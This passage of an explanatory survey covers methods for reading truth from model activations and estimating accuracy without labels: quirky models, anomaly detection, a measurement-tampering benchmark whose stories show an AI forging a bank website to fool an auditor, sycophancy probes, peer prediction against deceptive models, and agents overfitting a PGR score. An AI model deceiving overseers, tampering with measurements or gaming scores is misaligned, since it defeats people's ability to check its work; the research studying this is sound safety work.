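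If the most salient feature is the wrong one, a less salient feature might be the right one. The researchers therefore tried ensembles, which add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes. Some ensembles used random directions in the activations, and others used the leading principal components. They set the weights in two ways:

- **Consensus.** Add the probes one at a time. A probe that agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training examples gets a weight of 1. Otherwise it gets −1, which reverses its verdicts.
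- **Easy labels.** Give more weight to probes that do well on number comparisons. Under the published formula, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy set gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

They also tried training a single probe with the CCS loss on the hard examples and the ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. They hoped the CCS loss would find concepts that matter in the hard data and the easy labels would rule out the irrelevant ones.

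On LIAR, only the ensembles of principal components matched factual correctness better than political leaning, but they didn't solve the corresponding problem with news comments. One of these ensembles, weighted by the easy labels, ranked the mathematics solutions poorly in the mixture of mathematics and politics. Neither remedy worked reliably on all three challenges, although both sometimes beat the older methods.

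The weakness of consensus is that probes that all track the professor's opinion will also agree with one another. Easy labels should help more with distractions like political leaning. A probe that detects leaning has nothing to detect in a statement about two numbers, so it should score about 0.5 on the easy set and get little weight. But easy labels can't exclude a probe that predicts what a grader would say, because graders know which number is larger.

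### Failures that nobody notices

Canavan and colleagues note that they did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, or models that deliberately interfere with attempts to extract the truth. Developers might reduce imbalance by using a weak classifier's rough labels to even out the training set, although a distracting feature could corrupt those labels too. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and its two sizes scored very differently on the shell commands, so newer models may not give the same scores.

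Canavan and colleagues warn mainly that a method could fail unnoticed after testing, because developers most need these methods where they have no correct answers to measure accuracy against. They give the example of using a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method missed violations, its reports would look the same as if there had been none. The developers would get no warning from a good score on GSM8K, and might learn of the failure only after a catastrophe.

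They recommend testing methods on datasets that contain the difficulties expected in use. A method that passed their tests could still fail on a real task with a different difficulty.

The LIAR experiment suggests a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A developer could use the same method to label statements first for correctness and then for political leaning. If the two sets of labels were nearly identical, the method would probably be detecting only one of the two properties. But the developer would have to suspect political leaning before running the check, and the distracting features that most concern Canavan and colleagues include ones that people can't detect.

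## Models trained to err on cue: reading the truth from internal activations

When a method for reading the truth from a model's activations mislabels a political claim, either the method has failed or the model doesn't know the answer. Researchers can separate these explanations by training a model to give right answers in one setting and wrong ones in another. They then know the true answer to every question, the wrong answer the model has learned, and which of the two it was trained to give in each setting, so they can check the method's results against known answers.

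In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built quirky models to test ideas from the diamond story. These models make systematic errors only when a particular name appears in the prompt.

### Alice's answers and Bob's

Mallen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. They trained the model on correct answers when the prompt contained the name Alice, and on answers from a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob.

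| Question | When Bob's answer is "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | The result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the largest city in the region |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Its longitude is above zero |
| Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |

Bob therefore accepts 37 + 15 = 62 and rejects 37 + 15 = 52. Like the hurried graders' mistakes, his errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight language models separately on each dataset, producing 96 quirky models.

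For the main test, they trained linear probes on activations from the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. Two probes would fit the training labels, one that detects whether an answer is correct and one that predicts what the model will say. These probes agree when the model answers as Alice and disagree when it gives Bob's wrong answers.

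### How much of the truth the probes recovered

Mallen and colleagues adapted the performance gap recovered (PGR) to this test by using AUROCs and replacing the supervisor's score with a floor, which comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Both probes use the model's final layer, and all scores are for hard questions. On average, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

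| Probe | PGR on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 0.72 |
| Difference in means | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.60 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) | 0.54 |
| First principal component | 0.54 |

A contrast pair, as in CCS, is the same question written twice, once with each of its two answers. When the difficulty did not change, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap between Alice's prompts and Bob's.

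Results varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The best probe's PGR was 0.92 on film and product sentiment but 0.40 on science questions. On capital cities it was −1.03, but the floor and ceiling there were close together, at 0.89 and 0.93, so the ratio means little.

These scores also depend on which layer the probe reads. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest informative layer, which is the first layer where the probe's AUROC on familiar questions exceeds chance (0.5) by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. For example, if the best layer has an AUROC of 0.95, the cut-off is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.93.

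For supervised probes, a good score on Alice's easy questions was a poor guide to performance on Bob's hard ones. The scores of CCS and the principal-component method were better guides, but those methods did worse than supervised probes on the easy questions. When Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions instead of only the easy ones, the extra unlabelled data lowered their PGRs to 0.15 and 0.36.

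This is good evidence that a probe can find the truth when a model's output is wrong. It is weaker evidence about the human simulator in the diamond story, because a company there has no label that rules the simulator out. Here, Alice's training labels mark 37 + 15 = 62 as false, which rules out a probe that follows Bob's rule.

### Flagging an unfamiliar reason for an answer

If a probe can't be trusted to give the right answer, detecting that the model produced its answer in an unusual way may still help. This approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, needs trusted examples but no examples of the bad behaviour.

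Mallen and colleagues collected the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions. They calculated the average μ of these outputs and their covariance Σ, which records how much the outputs vary and how they vary together. For a new question with probe outputs *x*, the anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

This measures distance relative to normal variation. Suppose two outputs vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A change of 5 in the first gives a distance of 5, but the same change in the second gives only 0.5.

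The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. But the names may have made this too easy, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". A detector could do well by flagging any prompt with a name other than "Alice".

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by using 16 names for the truthful character and 16 for the unreliable one. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the truthful names and were tested on hard questions with other names. The Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. In nearly every dataset they compared on Mistral, adding names made detection harder or left it no better.

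Performance also varied greatly between tasks. This table averages many kinds of detector.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the failures on other tasks occurred because the model never learned to give the unreliable character's answers. Llama did learn to give those answers on the population and sentiment tasks, yet the detectors still performed close to chance. The population result is harder to interpret because the data had an extreme, unintended shift in the balance of true and false answers between easy and hard questions.

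The best single detector on each task did better, reaching 0.76 for sentiment on Mistral, but developers would need correct labels to know which one to choose. Detectors that could also learn from unlabelled test questions did better too, and the best averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Their approach suits a company that can collect suspicious cases over time, but not one that has to catch the first serious failure.

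On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 when both characters would give the same answer and 0.79 when they would give different ones. It was detecting the unreliable character's way of answering, even when that produced the right answer, so a flag doesn't mean that the answer is wrong.

### Detecting altered measurements

The Python vault dataset is one of four in the measurement tampering benchmark that Roger and colleagues published a few months before the quirky models. In each dataset, a method has to tell real outcomes from altered readings.

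Another dataset consists of stories in which an AI has to earn a certain profit for a company by a deadline. In some, the AI plans to fool an auditor instead, for example by forging the bank's website. The three measurements are what the auditor would learn from the website, a call to the bank and the transaction records. GPT-4 wrote the stories, predicted what the auditor would find and judged whether the company really made the money, so the answers treated as correct are also a model's judgements.

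About 11% of the training stories are trusted stories, which use simple language and contain no successful tampering. In another 13%, all three measurements falsely indicate a profit. The training method has no labels identifying these stories.

The technique that worked best on this dataset relies on tampering attempts that fail. If the website shows a profit but the bank reports an empty account, something has probably interfered with a measurement. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish such inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then used it to look for signs of tampering in cases where all the measurements agreed. If every attempt succeeded, there would be no inconsistent cases to train the probe on.

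It clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories but scored far below a probe trained on the correct answers. Some probes trained only on the trusted stories had an AUROC well below 0.5 on the harder stories, so they tended to rank fake profits above real ones, even though their training labels were correct.

On the dataset closest to ordinary software work, no technique beat the simplest baselines. The task is to judge whether a program is correct, with its test results as the measurements. An incorrect program can still pass. For example, a function that should add two numbers but only doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether their techniques failed because of a real weakness or because this dataset lacks the strong evidence that failed tampering can leave behind.

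The paper reports the vault results inconsistently. One passage has no technique coming close to the probe trained on correct answers, while another has four techniques nearly matching it. Either way, the benchmark used fixed examples, so it doesn't show what would happen if training rewarded a model for avoiding detection.

### Whether truth probes transfer between tasks

A probe is most useful if it works on tasks for which nobody has labels. Findings from 2025 conflict on whether probes can do this. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transferred among factual recall tasks but mostly failed elsewhere. It compares the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5, and only probes with similar directions transferred.

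*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found much better transfer in one test. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple factual statements were generally better at judging answers to MMLU questions than probes trained on MMLU itself.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers a way to reconcile such results. It tests probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes for any one of these worked well on the others. Ordinary cosine similarity between probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well they transferred between datasets. A version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more explained 98%, so two probes can look unrelated by the usual measure and still make similar judgements. But both measures require a probe trained on the new task, and therefore labels for it, so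 they can help explain a failure to transfer but a developer without labels can't use them to predict one.

Mallen and colleagues choose a layer based only on performance on the familiar task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, their rule would probably have selected one of the early layers whose probes misclassified negated statements.

The same researchers found that probes could identify true facts in early to middle layers but needed later layers to judge arithmetic and statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Adding only a few such steps made transfer much worse, even when the model needed no new facts. Asking the model to assess correctness changed the directions the probes found and could improve transfer to simple factual tasks. A probe validated with one prompt may therefore behave differently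 with another.

### Implanted errors and natural ones

The main objection to quirky models is that fine-tuning may implant errors that are unusually easy to separate from the truth. A quirky model learns to give both the right answer and Bob's answer to the same kinds of question, so training rewards it for distinguishing the two. If a company's labels all repeated its graders' mistakes, its model would not be trained to make this distinction and might not represent the truth separately.

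*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a related reason for caution. It compared 33 specially trained models with their originals and found that the differences in activations revealed what the training had been about, even on the first few words of unrelated text. An AI agent given these differences identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models.

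Those 33 models didn't include Mallen and colleagues' quirky models, and the effect wouldn't necessarily make their test easier. A shift that is the same for every input moves Alice's and Bob's examples equally, so a linear probe would rank them as before. The finding matters more as evidence that narrow training can leave unintended artefacts. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data removed most of this artefact, but in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

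Errors made on cue may also differ from deliberate lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user has a certain name. They compare it to an opossum playing dead, because it probably responds to a trigger without trying to make anyone believe anything. A detector that catches this reflex might miss a model that chooses its lies according to what its listener believes. They accept that detectors trained on simple cases may work on complex ones, as often happens in machine learning, but checking this would require reliable examples of complex cases.

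The best reply is that quirky models were meant to represent a different danger, a model that has learned its labellers' mistakes. A model would learn those by training on bad labels, which is also how Mallen and colleagues implanted Bob's errors. They give the example of a programming model that was trained on some insecure code and writes more of it when a prompt resembles those examples. Fine-tuning imitates the real cause of this kind of error reasonably well. Researchers can also make the imitation less artificial, as Johnston and colleagues did with the names. If a method fails even on implanted errors, developers have little reason to rely on it.

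Real graders' mistakes aren't labelled with a name, though, so researchers also need to test errors they did not implant, such as sycophancy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. It compared cases where the model switched to the expert's answer with cases where it kept its original one.

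Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth detected these changes with an AUROC of only about 0.55. Ordinary assistant training seems to have made this worse. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, transfer from probes trained on other kinds of truth fell from 0.74 before that training to 0.62 after it. This supports the objection, since probes that work on implanted errors may do much worse on errors that arise in normal development.

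However, a model that changes its answer may have been persuaded. Smith and colleagues found that prompts can sometimes change what a model appears to believe, and a user's claim to have a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence that the user is right. A persuaded model would not be contradicting its own belief, so a probe for such contradictions should detect nothing. Probes trained on the sycophancy cases themselves scored above 0.95, so the activations do differ between the two groups, but the difference may reflect whether the model agreed with the user rather than whether it believed its answer.

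## Agreement between models as a stand-in for an answer key

Probes need access to a model's activations, but some methods need only its outputs. These methods use the model's confidence, or how often it agrees with other models, to estimate how often it is right on new data. Researchers have tested most of them on image classifiers, using correct answers only to check the estimates.

### Counting confident answers

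Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence. A classifier gives each possible class a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. The method has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled images of the original kind that it did not train on. Suppose it gets 850 out of 1,000 right.
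2. Find the confidence level that exactly 850 of those images exceed. Suppose this threshold is 0.62.
3. Run the classifier on 1,000 unlabelled images of the new kind. If its confidence exceeds 0.62 on 700 of them, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

The method assumes only that the number of answers above the threshold will keep matching the number of correct answers, so the 850 confident answers don't have to be the 850 correct ones.

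This often works well. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the best version was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points for natural changes such as newly collected pictures. It did worse when the test images showed new kinds of a familiar class, such as when a classifier has learned "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. Across four datasets of this kind, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

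### Why no estimator works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that some failures are unavoidable. Suppose a classifier diagnoses an illness in everyone who has spots. In one city, half the people are ill, and 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy people have spots, so the classifier is right about 80% of the city's people. In a second city, 84% of people have spots, but nobody knows who is ill.

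The illness may be more common there but cause spots as often as before, in which case 90% of people are ill and the classifier is right 88% of the time. Or spots may be more common but indicate the illness as reliably as before, in which case 75% of people with spots are ill and the classifier is right only 77% of the time. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method that estimates the classifier's accuracy correctly in one case gets it wrong in the other.

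Working out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new inputs requires fixing the relation between those inputs and their correct answers. Because the new inputs have no labels, only an assumption about the shift can fix that relation.

The research-level proofs show how much can depend on this assumption. A model that predicts the graders' verdicts scores 70% on these proofs if the answer key records correctness, and 100% if it records the verdicts. The two keys agree on every school exercise, so an estimator has the same information whichever key the company means. Its estimate must therefore be off by at least 15 percentage points for one of them.

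### When agreement follows accuracy

Using several models gives developers a way to check part of the assumption. Researchers had already found that, for many shifts, classifiers' accuracies on the original and new data lie close to a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found the same pattern for agreement, the share of inputs on which two classifiers give the same answer. For neural networks, the two lines were also nearly the same:

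$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on original data}) + b,$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on new data}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on original data}) + b.$$

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which makes the lines straighter. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2.

Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so developers can find *a* and *b* from the agreement line and use them in the accuracy line. For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of a standard image test, the agreement line had *a* = 0.857 and *b* = −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on the original test has a Φ⁻¹ value of 1.645. The agreement line converts this to 1.205, or an accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

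The table shows how well the points fitted a line (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit) and the average error, in percentage points, of each of three estimates. The "line" column uses a refined version of the method that also uses each network's agreement with the others. The last column treats agreement as accuracy.

| New data | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | Line | Thresholded confidence | Plain agreement |
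|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |

On the last two datasets, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely. A developer could have seen agreement's poor fit without any labels and distrusted the estimates, a check that thresholded confidence doesn't offer.

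The warning can still fail. On another new version of the CIFAR test, agreement fitted a line almost perfectly (0.996), but the slope of that line was 0.839, while accuracy's was 0.768. The estimates were wrong by 3.9 points on average. A developer can check whether agreement follows a line without labels, but needs labels to check whether accuracy follows the same line.

Baek and colleagues have no theory that explains the match. The match did not hold for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, and they don't claim that it holds for every shift.

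### Confidence and variety

Agreement methods need several models, or at least several snapshots from one training run. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve measures that each use only one model's outputs. Some are based on confidence, some on dispersity (how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes), and some on both.

The nuclear norm performed best overall. It is calculated from a table of predictions with a row for each input and a column for each class. The score is the sum of the table's singular values, which describe how strongly the rows vary in independent directions, scaled so that the maximum is 1. An example with two images and two classes shows which predictions score highly.

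| Probabilities for the first image | Probabilities for the second image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |

For one model tested on many datasets, the nuclear norm's average R² with true accuracy was 0.984, compared with 0.891 for thresholded confidence. For ranking different models on one dataset, the average rank correlation was 0.883 for the nuclear norm and 0.760 for thresholded confidence. The two methods ranked ImageNet models about equally well, but on the cancer tissue images the correlation was 0.77 for the nuclear norm and only 0.11 for thresholded confidence.

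These figures measure how closely a score follows accuracy, not how far an estimate is from the true accuracy. To turn a nuclear norm into an accuracy estimate, developers need labelled datasets from other shifts. Deng and colleagues fitted their lines to artificially corrupted images and found that several real datasets lay close to those lines. Their comparison didn't include agreement between models, so it doesn't show whether the nuclear norm is better than the agreement line.

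The nuclear norm also assumes that the correct answers are varied. If both images in the table belong to the first class, the second row is perfectly accurate but scores only 0.71. In tests with unequal classes, the nuclear norm became less reliable once the smallest class was less than 0.4 times the size of the largest. The classes in a search for malicious code would be far more unequal than that.

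### How bad labels break the estimates

Thresholded confidence and the agreement line both start from accuracy on the original data, so they need reliable labels there. With the hurried graders' labels, the model that copies the graders appears to be 100% accurate. Its threshold is therefore lower than its confidence on any labelled solution, and its estimated accuracy on similar new solutions is close to 100%. The estimate for the truthful model is about 80%. In fact, the truthful model is close to 100% accurate and the copying model about 80%.

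Random label errors didn't stop trainers from finding the best model on familiar inputs, but they can reverse the relation between accuracy on familiar inputs and accuracy on unfamiliar ones, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They trained about 400 networks to identify what satellite images showed. In 90% of the training images, the label was paired with the region of the world shown, so a network could use the region as a shortcut. They added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and tested the networks on images taken later.

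| Training labels | Did the network fit all of them? | Relation between accuracy on original and later images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | No | Positive but weaker |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |

So in the last case, choosing the network with the best accuracy on the original data would have been a mistake. When the researchers removed the link between region and label but kept the noise, the two accuracies were almost unrelated.

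Sanyal and colleagues argue that a network can fit a random label error only by using irrelevant details of the image, because nothing relevant predicts the error. If those details change in new data, the network's answers change too. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, training on more data with noisy labels raised accuracy on the original distribution but lowered it on the shifted one. However, they chose a shift that worked against each model's weights, so the simulation shows what can happen rather than what usually does.

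They measured accuracy but not agreement, so it is unclear whether noisy labels reversed both relations or only the one for accuracy. If both reversed, the agreement line would slope downward and developers could see that something was wrong. If only the accuracy relation reversed, the agreement line would still look normal, and developers who relied on it would choose the wrong model.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

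The methods so far use agreement to make an estimate for a whole dataset, while peer prediction uses it to score individual answers. Researchers originally developed peer prediction to encourage crowd workers to answer honestly when nobody could check their work. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, doesn't judge the answers but predicts them. It estimates the probability of one participant's answer, then estimates it again after seeing another's. An answer *A<sub>s</sub>* scores well if it makes the other answers *A<sub>t</sub>* easier to predict:

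$$\text{score}(A_s) = \sum_t \big[\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)\big].$$

Internal Coherence Maximization uses a similar idea, but within one model and across different questions.

Suppose three models judge whether a proof is sound. Before seeing any verdicts, the expert assigns "sound" and "flawed" a probability of 0.5 each. After seeing one verdict, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to each other model agreeing. An answer then scores log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 for each other model that agrees with it and log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32 for each one that doesn't. The published procedure also compares each answer with itself, which this example omits.

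| Model | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sound | 0.68 − 1.32 = −0.64 |
| B | Sound | 0.68 − 1.32 = −0.64 |
| C | Flawed | −1.32 − 1.32 = −2.64 |

Only the ranking matters, and C comes last because two models disagree with it. A longer answer that explains a difficult step may help the expert predict how a less able model will get that step wrong, so the most informative answer doesn't have to be the most common one. A vague answer scores poorly because it gives the expert little help in predicting the others.

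### What the guarantee covers

The basic theorem assumes that each participant has a personal answer, and that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how those answers are related. Under these assumptions, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant or expert can expect to gain by changing strategy alone. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score.

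Models trained on different data may not share the same beliefs. A second theorem therefore allows beliefs to differ, provided that they come from one population and don't vary without limit. Let *V* be the sum of two limits, both on a logarithmic scale: how much one answer can change the probability of another, and how much two agents' probabilities for the same answer can differ. If there are *K* possible answers, it is enough for the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

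$$\frac{16V}{\epsilon}\,\log\left(\frac{V}{\epsilon}+\frac{K}{\delta}\right).$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can expect to gain more than ε by being dishonest. With four possible answers, *V* = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 1,500 participants and the same number of experts. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Neither theorem covers participants that coordinate their answers, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. The guarantee also covers only honesty, so a model that sincerely reports a wrong answer is still consistent with it.

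### A small expert and much larger models

To test peer prediction as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama 3.1 8B less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The expert was SmolLM, which has only 135 million parameters. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

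This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than using either SmolLM or a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. These results are good evidence that a model too weak to judge answers can still provide a useful training signal.

But the answers came from four copies of the 8-billion-parameter model, and only one was told to deceive. The false answers therefore came mainly from a minority. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if most of the copies gave the same wrong answer.

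In a second experiment, the researchers told some copies of a model to be honest and others to deceive, then measured how well the scores distinguished the two groups. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 0.135 and 7 billion. Peer prediction became better at identifying the deceptive copies as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge.

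One would expect the opposite from a judge, and the researchers call the result surprising. One possible reason is that a persuasive falsehood can fool a weak judge without helping it predict what the honest copies will say. However, the experiment measured whether a model had followed an instruction to deceive, so it doesn't show that a wider gap makes honest mistakes easier to detect.

### When models share a mistake

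Suppose the proof in the example is one of the 300 with an error the graders would miss, and that A and B have learned to predict the graders' verdicts. C, the only model that is right, gets the lowest score. Training on these scores would teach models to give the graders' verdict.

Comparing answers can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. Li and Cai show this for numerical answers. If three models answer 12, 13 and 14, the differences between their answers are the same whether the truth is 13 or 23. If it is 23, all three answers are about 10 too low, but that shared part of the error cancels out when one answer is subtracted from another.

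Results from 2025 suggest that models often make the same mistakes. In the weak-to-strong experiments by Goel and colleagues, the supervisor models got 20.8% of the yes-or-no questions wrong on average, and the ceiling models, which were trained on correct answers, got 13.7% wrong. Both were wrong on 10.8%, so the supervisors missed about 79% of the questions that the ceiling models missed. Given their training, the ceiling models can't have copied these mistakes from the supervisors' labels.

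| | Goel and colleagues' averages | If the errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| The models agree | 87.1% | 71.2% |
| Wrong when they agree | 12.4% | 4.0% |

Some of the difference is because certain tasks are harder for every model, which raises the average overlap. Still, when two of these models agreed, their answer was wrong roughly one time in eight.

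Models also share mistakes when one learns from another, as with the model trained on a larger model's labels to find names in text. Comparing those two models' answers would miss many of their errors.

The agreement line doesn't assume that errors are independent, so it can still give good estimates if models share mistakes to a similar extent on the original and new data. It fails when the shift adds mistakes that the models have in common. For example, several models that had learned to predict the graders' judgements would agree about as often on research-level proofs as on school exercises. The line would then predict nearly the same accuracy on both, although the models would be wrong about the 300 flawed proofs.

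Peer prediction is more vulnerable to shared mistakes, because they directly affect each answer's score. More participants help only if they make different mistakes. Adding models that learned from the same graders would lower C's score further.

To find mistakes that its models share, a company with a small budget for expert checking has to spend some of it on questions where the models all agree, as well as on those where they disagree. At the error rate in Goel and colleagues' experiments, 100 questions on which the models agree would include about 12 errors, though the company would find them only if its experts didn't make the same mistakes.

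## Automated researchers optimising the weak-to-strong score

A company that scores its methods against expert answers also has to decide how often the designers may see the scores. Seeing them a few times does little harm, but after thousands of times the designers may have a method that works well only on those questions. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an extreme case, in which AI agents worked on the weak-to-strong problem and could score their ideas as often as they liked. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes.

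### The testbeds and the agents

The study comes from Anthropic, and Wen had earlier led the work on Internal Coherence Maximization. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Both models are small, so each training run took less than two hours. The researchers built three testbeds, each a set of either-or questions with an in-distribution test split and an out-of-distribution (OOD) one.

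| Task | Training and familiar test data | OOD test data |
|---|---|---|
| Which chat reply is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competition, 2024 and 2025 |
| Is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The agents were nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own isolated computing environment, but they shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. They had no correct labels for the training or test data. Each agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR.

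The agents developed their methods only on the chat task. The researchers kept mathematics and coding for later tests because the agents had found ways to solve those two tasks without using the supervisor's labels.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. One trained the student on all the weak labels, and another used only the labels the supervisor was confident about. A third relied on the strong model's own untrained answers, and a fourth trained the strong model to write critiques to help the supervisor. The best method had a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task.

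The agents started with code for those methods and reached 0.97 after five further days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

This comparison is uneven. Two researchers working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods rather than inventing new ones. People also gave each agent a short, vague research direction to start from, such as combining weak-to-strong training with unsupervised elicitation. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that their final PGR was still almost three times the researchers' score.

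The PGR of 0.97 is harder to interpret because scoring was unlimited. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of 1,000 test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. An agent trains 100 versions of one method, changing only the random seed, and each has a true accuracy of 65%, for a PGR of 0.25. Chance alone gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the best of them would score about 68.8%, for a PGR of 0.44, even though its true accuracy is still 65%.

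Versions of one method make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect of a single round would be smaller. But in an extreme case, an agent repeatedly tried many seeds, picked the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set.

They also checked whether the methods grew more complicated as the scores rose, which would suggest that the agents were adding tricks specific to one dataset. Complexity rose with the PGR at first, then levelled off while the PGR kept climbing. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents could still have overfitted the test questions by choosing a lucky seed, which doesn't make a method more complicated.

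### How one of the best methods works

Wen and colleagues describe five methods in detail, which scored between 0.62 and 0.93 on the chat task. They don't identify the method that reached 0.97. The best of the five builds on Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which finds a direction in a model's activations that gives consistent answers to paired versions of a question. Here each pair shows the same two replies in opposite orders.

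1. Train a CCS probe on each layer of the strong model and keep the one with the lowest loss. Of the probe's two possible readings, choose the one that agrees with the supervisor on most examples.
2. Compare the probe's verdict with the weak label on each training example. If they agree, give the example a weight equal to the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, give it a very small weight.
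3. Fine-tune the strong model for one pass, using the heavily weighted examples more often.
4. Make small random changes to the fine-tuned weights and try each one on 200 unlabelled training examples. Move the weights towards the changes that make the model's answers more confident and more consistent.
5. Do all this with 16 random seeds and average the resulting models' answers, leaving out the extremes.

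Step 4 needs a score that doesn't depend on labels. Let *p* be the probability the model gives to the first reply being better, and *p′* the same probability after the two replies have swapped places. The score for one example is

$$\big(1 - |p - (1 - p')|\big) \times |2p - 1|.$$

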